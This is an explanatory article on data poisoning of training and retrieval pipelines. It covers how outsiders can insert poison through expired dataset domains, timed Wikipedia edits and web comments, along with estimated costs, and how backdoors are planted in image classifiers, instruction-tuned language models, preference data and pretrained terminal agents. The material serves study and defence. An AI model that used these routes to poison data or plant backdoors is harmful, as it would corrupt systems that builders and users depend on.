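# Data poisoning of training and input pipelines: attacks, cross-checking of sources, and what cross-checking costs

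## What data poisoning is and how a data pipeline works

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data that an AI system learns from or reads while in use. A poison is a data item, such as a web page, a labelled photograph or a database row, that someone has added or altered to change how the system behaves. The attacker only needs to put a poison where the system's builders, or the system itself, will later collect it, and does not have to break into the computers that run the system.

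Poison can enter a system through its training data or its inputs. Poisoned training data changes the model, so it can affect any later answer to any user. Poisoned inputs leave the model unchanged and affect only the answers for which the system reads them. Not everyone counts this second case as poisoning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, uses the word only for the training stage. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) found that even for training, some researchers mean only changes to the data, while others include tampering with the training procedure, which the review calls model poisoning. The wider sense, which includes inputs, suits anyone who has to protect a pipeline, because the same edited web page can end up in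 both future training data and today's search results.

### From spam filters to language models

The earliest targets were e-mail spam filters, and they are still the easiest place to see the mechanism. A Bayesian spam filter counts how often each word turns up in spam and in legitimate mail. From the counts it estimates, for each word t, how likely a message containing t is to be spam:

P(spam | t) = P(t | spam) P(spam) / [P(t | spam) P(spam) + P(t | legitimate) P(legitimate)]

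The filter then combines the estimates for the words in a message into one score. If half of all mail is spam, and "meeting" appears in 1% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail, the estimate for "meeting" is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10), or about 0.09. If spammers then put "meeting" in 10% of their messages and the filter retrains on those messages, the estimate rises to 0.5, and the word no longer counts as evidence that a message is legitimate.

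Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, tried this on a public collection of e-mail. They added 100 of the thousand most common English words to the body of each spam message. The retrained filter still caught the spam but threw away far more legitimate mail. They doubted the attack would work outside the laboratory, because the most active spammers would all have to cooperate, and any who dropped out would get more of their own spam delivered.

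Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, reviewed the published attacks then called "Bayesian poisoning", including his own from 2004. Most of them padded a message with innocent words to get that one message past the filter, without corrupting what the filter learned. He then tried to do that by flooding a filter with one-word spam messages. It took 341,700 of them to get 101 real spam messages delivered. He concluded that poisoning was real, "but either impractical or defeatable".

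In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a popular filter, with e-mails that each contained an entire dictionary. With 101 such messages in a training set of 10,000, the filter misclassified so much legitimate mail that most users would have gained nothing by keeping it on. The figure of 1% makes the attack look smaller than it was, because the messages were so long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail together. A poisoning rate (the poisoned share of all training data) is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts items or tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. It also differs from the absolute number of poisoned items.

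In 2004, Stern and colleagues trained a filter on poisoned mail, two years before what Vassilev and colleagues identify as the first known poisoning attack, which targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms. In the 2017 BadNets experiment, researchers planted a hidden behaviour in image classifiers by adding a small patch to some of the training pictures. Researchers then applied the idea to language models, and by 2025 they had planted a backdoor in a pretrained model with only 250 documents.

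### The path of a training document

Someone might post a comment under an online article about cars, praising one manufacturer over a rival in the hope that future chatbots will do the same. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) followed such comments from the web page to the finished model. To avoid harming live sites, they worked on saved copies of pages, replacing existing comments with their own short texts, which averaged 37.5 words.

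A crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, first has to find the page. Many builders start from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages. Extraction software then keeps the main text and strips out menus and layout, and it may also remove comments. Next, rule-based filters drop pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols, and a language filter keeps only English. Finally, a quality classifier, a small model that scores text, drops pages that score below a threshold for their topic.

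The middle column below gives the rates that Graf and colleagues measured; the right-hand one applies them in turn to 100,000 crawled pages.

| Step | Share that passes | Pages left |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Page has a comment section | 3.4% | 3,400 |
| Comment survives text extraction | 71.9% | 2,445 |
| Page passes the rule-based filters | 28.8% | 704 |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 284 |
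| Page passes the quality filter | 47.1% | 134 |

So an attempt on a random page has about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training set. Genuine comments passed the three filters 7.2% of the time and planted ones 5.5%, and Graf and colleagues found no significant effect from replacing genuine comments with planted ones. Pages mostly fail because of their language, length or style rather than because of the attack, so an attacker who picks well-written English pages should have a better chance than average.

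Other builders' pipelines are similar. For the open language model that *Olmo 3* (2025) documents, rule-based filters removed 76% of the web pool and the English filter another 2.5%. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a pipeline that also removes near-duplicates, screens for sensitive content and uses fine-tuned language models to judge quality. Its one step aimed at hostile sources is a block list of known malicious domains, which doesn't help when the poison is under an article on a respectable site. Some builders also have a language model rewrite web text before training. When Graf and colleagues tested this, the rewriting removed poison made up of nonsense or repeated instructions, but about two thirds of the planted claims remained.

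The remaining data goes into pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. In this stage, the model learns to predict the next token across the whole collection. Graf and colleagues pretrained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text in which between 0.001% and 0.1% of the tokens came from text favouring one of two rivals, such as Boeing and Airbus. The models shifted clearly towards the favoured name, even on comparisons that were not in the poisoned text.

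Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant or agent. Builders fine-tune it on examples of good answers, train it on people's preferences between answers, and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others. Fine-tuning on clean examples removed much of the planted brand preference. The smallest model kept about 40% of the effect, and the 709-million-parameter model kept under 15%. But these models are much smaller than the ones people use, and a mild brand preference may be easier to remove than other behaviours. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which behaviours planted during pretraining survived both supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

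By the time the builder deploys the model, all that remains of the comment is a slight change in the model's parameters. There is no text to find and delete, and removing the comment's effect may require retraining the model from scratch.

### The path of a document that a system reads while in use

Many systems also fetch documents at the time of use and give them to the model as evidence, a process known as retrieval. Suppose an employee asks a company's financial assistant for a supplier's operating cash flow. The system searches its knowledge base, picks the few documents that best match the question, and places them in the model's input alongside the question. The model then uses that input to write its answer. Developers like retrieval because they can update the information the system uses without retraining.

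An attacker can also change an answer immediately by editing the cash-flow figure in the right document, without waiting for a crawl or having a training run dilute the effect. But the document has to match the question well enough for the search to select it, and its influence ends when someone corrects or removes it. Poisoning an agent's long-term memory falls between poisoning training data and poisoning a retrieved document, because the model doesn't change but a poisoned note can affect one task after another.

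Poisoned inputs are easy to confuse with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a line in a web page that tells an assistant to forward the user's mail. Vassilev and colleagues attribute this weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel. A model that never obeyed instructions found in documents would ignore the hidden line, but the false cash-flow figure would work as well as before, because the model would still be reasoning correctly from bad evidence. One page can carry both attacks. Poisoned training data differs even more from prompt injection, since the attacker's text need not be in the input when the user asks a question.

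Data poisoning is deliberate, unlike ordinary errors such as outdated web pages or pictures mislabeled by tired annotators. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, class the confident falsehoods that can result from noisy data as mainly a reliability problem, with no active attacker. Nobody can determine intent from a single item, because a wrong date looks the same whether someone mistyped it or planted it. But unlike someone who makes an accidental error, an attacker can look for gaps in a filter. The attacker Graf and colleagues have in mind can run publicly released filtering tools on a text before posting it.

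### What attackers want and what they can reach

Some attackers want to do general damage. The dictionary e-mails, for example, made the whole filter useless. Builders tend to notice such attacks because their routine measurements show the drop in performance.

Other attackers want to cause one specific error and leave everything else working. Nelson and colleagues imagined a contractor who wants a rival's bid to land in the client's spam folder. The contractor sends the client spam containing words likely to appear in the bid, such as the names of the rival's products and employees. The researchers simulated this attack for 20 different target e-mails, using 300 attack messages against an inbox of 5,000. An attacker who guessed 30% of the words in each target changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets.

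A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a trigger (a word, a pattern or a situation) is present. Ordinary testing can miss it because the system otherwise behaves normally. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks that require control of both the training data and the later inputs, since somebody has to present the trigger. This is true of triggers such as a sticker or a rare string of letters, but less so of some attacks that Fendley and colleagues catalogue, in which the trigger is a topic or concept and innocent users may set off the behaviour just by raising the subject.

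An attacker's access matters as much as their goal. Anyone on the web can try to place text in pretraining data, or on pages that a system may later retrieve. Outsiders could also submit data to the systems in the real cases that Vassilev and colleagues list, and those systems all kept learning from new submissions after release. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than a day in 2016, spammers sent Gmail millions of messages to mistrain its filter, and someone submitted variants of a ransomware family to the file-checking service VirusTotal so that it would misclassify that family.

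Contractors and volunteers have more direct access to the training pipeline than people who post on the web. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), organisations typically collect instruction examples through crowdsourcing or from open-source contributors, and have trouble vetting them. These examples teach the model how to respond to requests, so a contributor can target its behaviour more precisely than someone who leaves comments on web pages. An insider with the right permissions may be able to alter labels, training code, the model's parameters or the knowledge base directly. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* makes a similar distinction, noting that attacks on post-training, on an agent's memory or on its retrieval base are effective but assume access that an arbitrary web user lacks. For retrieval, this is true of a private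 knowledge base, but much less so of a system that searches the open web.

### How to score an attack and a defence

The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker's intended behaviour occurs. For a backdoor, the test cases are inputs that contain the trigger. The rate needs to be compared with a baseline. For example, a model with no preference between two aircraft makers would still choose the attacker's preferred maker about half the time, so a success rate of 55% would be a small effect.

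Clean accuracy is how well the system performs when no attack is present. An attacker who plants a backdoor wants a high success rate with clean accuracy unchanged, so that nobody becomes suspicious. An attacker who wants to cause general damage succeeds by lowering clean accuracy. A chatbot has no single "accuracy", so Fendley and colleagues use the term "clean performance" and allow several measures of it at once.

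Judging a filter or other detector also takes two numbers. Recall is the share of bad items it catches, and the false positive rate is the share of good items it wrongly removes. Recall alone is misleading. In the spam experiment of Stern and colleagues, poisoning raised the filter's recall from 99.6% to 100% but lowered its precision, the share of flagged messages that really were spam, from 84.7% to 67.1%. The collection held 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones, so the number of legitimate messages in the spam folder rose from about 87 to about 235, and the false positive rate rose from 3.6% to 9.8%.

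When poisoned documents are rare, even a filter with a low false positive rate can remove more clean documents than poisoned ones. For example, if 1,000 of a million documents are poisoned, a filter with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate removes 900 poisoned documents and 9,990 clean ones, and leaves 100 poisoned documents in place. Whether the filter is worth using depends on how scarce clean data is and how much harm the remaining 100 poisoned documents can do.

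## Finding where outsiders can add to the training data

To protect training data, a builder first needs a list of every place where someone outside the organisation can write something that may end up in it. The easiest way to make the list is to trace the contents of each dataset in the final training mix back to a person typing, uploading or clicking something. This can take several steps, because people often make datasets out of other datasets. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, mention two image collections that consist almost entirely of pictures from a larger one, LAION-2B-en. Anyone who trains on either collection inherits the weak points of LAION-2B-en, perhaps without having heard of it.

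For a typical language or image model, the list looks something like this:

| Where outsiders can write | Who can do it | What stands in the way |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comments on other people's web pages | Anyone, though many sites require an account | Moderators, text extraction, the builder's filters |
| Their own websites | Anyone who rents a domain | The crawler may never visit; the builder's filters |
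| Web addresses in a published dataset | Whoever owns the domain on the day of the download | A comparison with the original file, if anyone makes one |
| Wikipedia | Almost anyone | Volunteer editors, then the builder's filters |
| Public code repositories | Anyone with an account | Licence checks and code filters |
| Fine-tuning examples and preference ratings | Contractors and volunteers | Reviewers |
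| Feedback buttons and saved conversations | Users of the product | The builder's choice of what to train on |

These places differ enormously in how likely an outsider's text is to survive. Graf and colleagues estimate the chance with a method they call HALFLIFE, which multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(attacker can write on the page) × P(text is captured, if written) × P(text passes the filters, if captured)

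An attacker who wants n poisoned documents in the training set needs about n / P(included) attempts. Builders can measure the last two probabilities for their own pipeline as Graf and colleagues did, by putting harmless marked text into saved pages and counting how much of it remains at the end of the pipeline.

### Buying web addresses that a dataset lists

An attacker on the open web has to guess which pages a builder will collect, unless the builder uses a dataset whose web addresses are public. Large image datasets are often too big or too legally risky to distribute as files, so the publisher releases a list of web addresses with a caption for each image, and each user downloads the images. The image at an address may change between the time the publisher looks at it and the time a user downloads it. Carlini and colleagues use the term "split-view poisoning" for an attack that exploits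 this gap.

The simplest version works because people only rent domain names. When someone stops paying for a name, anyone else can register it and serve a different picture at the old address. The attacker can't change the captions, which are in the published list, but can choose domains whose pictures have captions that suit the attack.

Carlini and colleagues looked for expired domains in ten datasets in 2022. In LAION-400M, a list of about 408 million captioned images, 0.71% of the images were at expired domains. An attacker who first bought the domains with the most images per dollar could have controlled at least 0.01% of the dataset, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. New datasets were vulnerable too. Control of 0.1% of COYO-700M would have cost $1,000 on the day it came out, because some domains had expired during the nearly one year its publisher spent collecting the images.

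The attack only affects people who download the images after the domain changes hands, so the researchers also checked whether anyone still did. They bought six expired domains per dataset, logged the requests, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 images for each of ten targets in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image model on it. The model gave six of the ten target pictures the label the researchers had chosen, so the attack does not require control of the captions.

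They found no sign that anyone had done this. In the two datasets they searched, the only suspicious domain belonged to a speculator who showed advertisements at every image address. Tramèr, one of the researchers, told IEEE Spectrum that there might not yet be enough incentive to poison the data, but that companies would have a strong incentive once search engines used these models and poisoning could make them favour a brand.

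Six of the ten datasets now come with a fingerprint of each original file, so that a downloader can discard any image that has changed, and the researchers added an option to check fingerprints to the most popular download tool. But users can leave the check off, and three large datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper had no fingerprints. Anyone who inherits a set of images from such a list should find out when they were downloaded and whether the check was on.

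### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawling its live site and instead offers dataset builders periodic copies of every article. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a bad edit made at a random time is unlikely to be in the next copy. But the copy keeps whatever was on the page when the copying program reached it, even if an editor fixes the page a minute later. An attacker can exploit this by making an edit just before the program reaches the page, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning.

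In 2022, Wikipedia copied its English edition twice a month. Each run took almost a day and copied the articles in a fixed order at a nearly constant speed, so an article copied nine hours into one run would be copied about nine hours into the next. The researchers could predict most articles' copy times to within about half an hour.

The attacker still has to time each edit well, because one made too late misses the snapshot and one made too early gives the volunteers time to undo it. The researchers studied 18 months of Wikipedia's edit history, without making any edits of their own, and found that about 32% of reversals came more than an hour after the edit. They estimated that with the best timing, at least 6.5% of malicious edits would get into the snapshot. At that rate, poisoning 250 articles would take about 3,800 edits.

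The estimate ignores Wikipedia's limits on editing speed and its bans on abusers, which would interrupt anyone making that many malicious edits. It also allows the attacker only one try per article, so it is too low for someone who targets a particular page and tries repeatedly.

Smaller Wikipedia editions are often easier targets. Of the 35 other languages studied, 22 had higher rates than English, and the highest was 25.3%. Shorter snapshots are easier to predict, and builders of models for these languages tend to depend more on Wikipedia.

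The researchers proposed copying the articles in random order, or holding each copy back so that trusted editors' corrections could still go in. They calculated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that volunteers catch from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. It has since deprecated the old copies and now offers a new kind of export. *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML*, the task page for the new system, gives reliable service as the reason for the change. The timing weakness may therefore remain, so a builder should check how long an edit has to stay up before an export includes it.

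### Commenting on other people's pages

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the collection used to train Olmo 3. Most of the rest are ordinary web pages, where a stranger can most easily add text by leaving a comment. Starting from a scan of 181,857 crawled pages, Graf and colleagues measured rates that give a comment about a 0.13% chance of inclusion (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055).

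In the 2025 experiment, 250 documents were enough for a backdoor. An attacker would need roughly 190,000 attempts (250 / 0.0013) to get that many into the training set.

The job is smaller than that figure suggests. The figure counts every page the attacker tries, and nearly all of those have no comment section, which software can detect in a moment. The attacker would post only about 6,300 comments. But in a separate count of 372,883 pages with comments, only 23% let people post without an account. An attacker unwilling to register anywhere would have to go through more than 800,000 random pages to find 6,300 that would take a comment, which still seems feasible for one person with automated tools.

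The true odds could be higher or lower than 0.13%. Because Graf and colleagues worked on saved pages, their estimate doesn't account for moderators or most defences against bots. They were able to post automated comments on their own installation of WordPress, the software behind 85% of the pages with comments, but it had only the default settings.

Graf and colleagues tested whether an attacker could get more comments past the filters by tailoring the text to them. They had GPT-4.1 rewrite comments over several rounds, telling it each time which ones had survived. The survival rate didn't rise significantly, as one would expect if pages mostly fail the filters for reasons unrelated to the planted comment.

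Advertisements don't work as a route into the training data, even though anyone can pay to appear on thousands of sites at once. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 crawled pages. They found no text advertisements, and 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. An advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl saves the page without running them.

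They then opened 10,000 of the pages in a real browser. Most of the advertisements now appeared, but inside separate frames whose text a crawler can't read from the surrounding page. About 6% of the slots contained readable text, all of it stray code or links that Google had generated to fill the space. A builder can therefore cross automated advertising off the list. Sponsored articles should stay on it, because site owners publish them as ordinary text and the study didn't cover them.

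### Serving poison to crawlers

Website owners can publish text without a moderator's approval, and they can show crawlers different text from what human visitors see. A volunteer campaign called Poison Fountain asks them to do this. Futurism reported on the campaign's launch in January 2026. On its website, Poison Fountain describes machine intelligence as a threat to humanity and says its makers "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An anonymous member told The Register that the people behind it work for major US AI companies, but the article offers no other evidence.

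When a crawler visits a participating site, the site passes the request to the campaign's server, which sends back newly generated text or code containing mistakes. For *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), the most thorough study of the campaign so far, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues collected 2,000 responses in August 2026. Of these, 98% were unique, so a builder can't block the poison by recognising copies of it. Three members of the team checked 322 responses by hand for invented facts, misused programming interfaces and broken logic. They found at least one such defect in 68%, and the rest were apparently harmless.

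Crawlers are known to have collected very little of this material. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 14 Poison Fountain documents, all from the developer's address. Zhang and colleagues also looked up one site where somebody else had installed the tool, and Common Crawl had no record of it. But AI companies run their own crawlers and don't publish what they collect, so the total could be much higher.

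Whether the documents would then survive filtering depends heavily on the pipeline. Zhang and colleagues ran Poison Fountain's text through their reproductions of three public pipelines. The filters for the C4 dataset kept 50.8% of it, those for FineWeb kept 13.0%, and those for DCLM-baseline kept 0.1%. The filters removed text because of its format, not its mistakes. Because the results vary so much, the 0.13% that Graf and colleagues got from a single open pipeline is a poor guide to other pipelines, and builders need to measure their own.

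The poisoned code passed filtering more often than the poisoned text. The filters of StarCoder2, an open code model, accepted 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of ordinary GitHub files. But StarCoder2's training code came from repositories, not web pages, so someone would first have to upload the poison to a repository, which a separate tool called Slopinator already automates.

Nobody knows whether Poison Fountain has harmed any model, and Zhang and colleagues didn't train one on its output. Fourteen documents is far fewer than 250, and even that comparison overstates the campaign's potential, because a backdoor needs many documents that teach the same response, while Poison Fountain's mistakes are all different. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes another group of volunteers, on Reddit, who got an AI search summary to repeat a false story about Donald Trump's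 death, but a search summary can repeat a planted page without the model being trained on it.

There is better evidence that unwanted text of this general kind can get all the way into a training set. Nepenthes, a tool from January 2025, traps crawlers in an endless maze of computer-generated nonsense to waste their time. Zhang and colleagues searched the parts of FineWeb, a published training set, that came from two crawls and found one Nepenthes page. The crawl it came from had stored 34 pages from the maze, and their reproduction of FineWeb's filters lets through 3.0% of such pages, which predicts about one. One page isn't much to go on, but it allowed a simulated survival rate to be compared with a real outcome, and the two agreed.

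### Contributing after pretraining

Outsiders also supply much of the data for post-training. Contractors write example answers or say which of two answers is better, volunteers contribute examples to open datasets, and users press feedback buttons or have conversations that the developer later trains on.

*Poison with Style* (2026) describes an attack on the examples used to fine-tune a code-writing model. For one type of security flaw, the poisoned model wrote vulnerable code in response to 90.9% of prompts with the trigger and 5.8% of prompts without it. The original model's rate was 3.4%, so someone testing the poisoned model without knowing the trigger would have seen an increase of 2.4 percentage points. The experiment started with the poison already in the fine-tuning data, so it provides little evidence about how hard it is to insert the poison.

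Builders can't rely on their web filters to remove poisoned preference data. Zhang and colleagues tested public filtering pipelines on a published attack that hides a backdoor in preference ratings, so that a safety-trained model answers harmful requests when a particular word is present. The pipelines let through poisoned and clean examples at rates that never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points.

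The main obstacle for a contractor who wants to poison the data is human review. Suppose a contractor submits 200 poisoned examples, reviewers check a random 5% of all submissions, and they recognise half of the poison they see. Each poisoned example then has a 2.5% chance of being caught, so about 195 of the 200 get through. But the chance that reviewers catch at least one is 1 − 0.975²⁰⁰, or more than 99%. Spot checks like these are therefore very good at exposing a contractor who submits a lot of poison, even though they directly remove almost none of it. To find the rest, the builder has to know who wrote each example and go back through everything that contractor submitted. A contractor who submits only 20 poisoned examples has a 60% chance that reviewers catch none of them.

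An attacker can open many accounts to submit user feedback, and how much influence this gives them depends on how the builder chooses which ratings to train on. Suppose a builder draws 100,000 ratings at random from 10 million. An attacker who submitted 10,000 of the 10 million would get about 100 into the training set, or 0.1% of it. Now suppose the builder wants even coverage and draws 100 ratings from each of 1,000 topics. If an obscure topic has only 500 genuine ratings, an attacker who adds another 500 will supply about half of the ratings drawn for that topic, after submitting only a twentieth as many ratings as in the first example.

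## How backdoor poisoning works

Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor because of how training works. Training adjusts a model's parameters to make its total error on the training data, called the loss, as small as possible. If an attacker has added poison, the total has two parts:

loss = Σ (over clean items) ℓ(f(x), y) + Σ (over poisoned items) ℓ(f(T(x)), t)

Here f(x) is the model's output for input x, and ℓ is the loss on one item. A clean item pairs an input x with its correct answer y. A poisoned item pairs T(x), which is x with the attacker's trigger added, with t, the answer the attacker wants. *SpikeTimer* (2026), a paper on protecting models from copying, multiplies the second sum by a weight that sets the strength of the attack. An attacker who can only contribute data sets that weight indirectly, by adding more or less poison.

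Reducing one sum barely interferes with reducing the other. Clean items don't contain the trigger, so the first sum stays the same whatever the model does when the trigger is present. Training can therefore make both sums small by keeping the normal behaviour and adding an exception for the trigger, which a test on clean data doesn't activate.

### How a trigger gains influence

Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, used a very simple classifier to work out which poison would be most effective, and the same calculation shows how a backdoor forms. The classifier judges whether a review is positive. It multiplies the count of each word or phrase by a learned weight, adds up the results to get a score s, and converts the score into a probability, p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). The attacker wants any review that mentions James Bond to count as positive.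 For an item labelled positive, the loss changes with the weight of "James Bond" at the rate

∂L/∂w = −n / (1 + eˢ) = −n(1 − p)

where n is the number of times the name appears. The minus sign means that training on the item raises the weight.

If the name doesn't appear, n is zero and the review has no effect on the weight. So if few clean reviews mention James Bond, little pushes the weight back down. If the name does appear, the push depends on how wrong the classifier was. A glowing review that it already rates 95% likely to be positive gives a push of 0.05. If the attacker labels a scathing review as positive and the classifier rates it 5% likely to be positive, the push is 0.95, or 19 times as much. The mislabelled review also raises the weights of words like "dreadful", but clean reviews soon lower those again.

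Suppose the weight of "James Bond" reaches 6. A bad review without the name still scores −3, which the classifier converts to a 5% chance of being positive. Adding the name raises the score to +3 and the chance to 95%.

Something similar happens in neural networks, which learn their own features instead of using a fixed list of words. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) analyses a simplified network in which the poison creates a detector for the trigger. The detector's strength is proportional to the share of poison and to the square of the trigger's size. Its effect on the final decision grows with the fourth power of that size, so a trigger twice as large has 16 times the effect.

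The detector may also respond to inputs that lack the original trigger. According to *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), the trigger works by shifting the network's internal representation of an input in a particular direction, and other changes to the input can cause the same shift. A builder who trains a model to ignore one known trigger may therefore leave the backdoor in place.

### Stickers and sunglasses

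The first demonstrations used images. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) imagined a customer who pays an outside company to train a model and checks only its accuracy on test pictures. Acting as a dishonest company, they copied some of the training pictures of handwritten digits, brightened one pixel in the corner of each copy, and changed its label. They tried all 90 ways of relabeling one digit as another. In each case, the model gave the attacker's label to at least 99.9% of pictures with the bright pixel, and its error rate on clean pictures rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

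They then pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto pictures of stop signs and labelled them as speed-limit signs. The poisoned model classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a model trained without the poisoned images. When the researchers stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

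The backdoors weren't always so well hidden. With a picture of a bomb as the trigger, average accuracy on clean signs fell only to 87.1%, but accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. Someone who checked each type of sign separately could have noticed a problem, but couldn't have identified it from the accuracy figures alone.

Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the sign model that became active only when the trigger was present. These neurons still responded to the trigger after the researchers retrained the last layers of the network on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The trigger lowered the retrained model's accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%, compared with a drop from 72.7% to 70.2% for a model without the backdoor.

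Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* that an attacker could plant a backdoor just by adding pictures to the training data, without controlling the training run or knowing anything about the model or the rest of its data. They attacked a face-recognition system trained on about 600,000 pictures. They added 57 pictures of various people with the same purple sunglasses edited in, all labelled with the target's name. The system then identified about 90% of faces wearing those sunglasses as the target. Other glasses had no effect, and accuracy on clean pictures hardly changed.

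The 57 poisoned pictures made up less than 0.01% of the data. But the data covered 1,283 people, with an average of about 470 pictures each, so the poisoned pictures would have made up about a tenth of those labeled with a typical target's name. That share may explain the attack's success better than the overall poisoning rate does.

The size of the trigger also mattered. When the glasses were faded to 20% opacity in the training pictures, 57 poisoned pictures gave a success rate above 90% with purple sunglasses but 7.25% with thin black frames. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the sunglasses cover more of the face. Real glasses were less reliable than edited ones. Two of five volunteers fooled the system in every photograph after 40 poisoned pictures, while the other three still failed in some photographs after 200.

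### Backdoors in fine-tuning examples

If a language model learns many tasks at once, a trigger can also work on tasks the attacker never poisoned. Wan and colleagues fine-tuned models on ten datasets with about 500 examples each, and put 100 mislabelled examples mentioning James Bond into five of them. They then tested the models on negative texts containing the name, from 13 tasks that were not in the training data. A model with 3 billion parameters classified 92.8% of these texts as positive.

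The model learned the backdoor more slowly than the normal behaviour. After two of the ten passes through the data, its accuracy on clean examples was within 4.5 points of its final level, but the attack succeeded only 21.4% of the time. Stopping training early is therefore a partial defence, if the builder can accept the lower accuracy.

In another experiment, Wan and colleagues tried to make models produce useless output on any task whenever the trigger appeared. When they put 756 poisoned examples into two training tasks, the trigger lowered scores on unseen tasks by 10.6 points, hardly more than the 8.1 points for a clean model. When they spread the same number over 36 tasks, the drop was more than 40 points. This makes sense if the model learns whatever the poisoned examples have in common, because the more tasks the examples come from, the less they share besides the trigger.

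### Backdoors in human preference data

In the usual form of preference training, a separate reward model learns to predict which of two answers people will prefer. It gives each answer a score r, and its training minimises

−log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

where σ is the same function that turned the score s into a probability. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises above the other's. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

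*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) simulated a contractor who writes harmful requests, adds a secret word to each, and marks the more harmful answer as better. A reward model trained on data with 212 poisoned conversations (0.5% of the total) ranked the safer answer higher in 42.5% of pairs with the secret word, compared with 73.3% for a clean reward model. Without the secret word, the poisoned model was as accurate as the clean one.

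Changing the language model itself took about ten times as much poison as corrupting the reward model. The contractor can't write the answers used in reinforcement learning, so the language model has to produce a harmful answer by itself before the corrupted reward model can reward it. Harmful answers to requests with the secret word appeared only when the researchers poisoned 5% of the data, or 3% if they trained for twice as long or poisoned requests about only one topic. The experiment assumed that nobody checked the contractor's choices and that the developer used the same prompts in both training stages.

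Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), a simpler method that trains the language model without a reward model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. This removes the step that protected the model in the earlier experiment. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor through DPO by poisoning as little as 0.5% of the data, compared with at least 4% for reinforcement learning.

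Even with DPO, a model can learn the attacker's preference without reliably acting on it. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), poisoning 10% of the pairs raised the share of comparisons in which a model favoured the attacker's answer from 6.5% to 98.7%, but the model wrote such answers to new prompts less often than that. One possible reason is that DPO only compares two answers, so it can widen the gap between their probabilities without making the preferred one likely.

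Testing an attack on a single training stage can also make it look weaker than it is. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in fine-tuning examples that taught models to refuse harmful requests. Clean preference training then reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost zero. When they poisoned only the data for direct preference optimization (DPO), at a rate of 1.5%, the attack succeeded 92.8% of the time. But in the same small model, poisoning 1% of the DPO data and 0.5% of the refusal examples, or about 22 of 4,500, gave a 100% success rate.

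The difference was larger with reinforcement learning. Poisoning 5% of the preference data did almost nothing alone, but it worked on the larger models when the fine-tuning data was poisoned too. The clean preference training had evidently suppressed the first backdoor without removing it. Rando and Tramèr also poisoned both stages in their main experiments, though they report that the attack works with clean fine-tuning data too. A builder who tests each dataset by training only one stage on it could therefore approve two datasets that are dangerous together.

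### A backdoor that survives from pretraining to a working agent

All these attackers had access to the labelled data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tests whether an attacker who can only put text on the web can plant a backdoor in an agent. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, with the design of the open Qwen3 models. Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that writes terminal commands, through fine-tuning on about 150,000 examples, DPO on 9,369 pairs about safety, and reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks.

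The attacker wants the agent to write a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The command is always the same, but the attacker can change the script even after the agent is in use.

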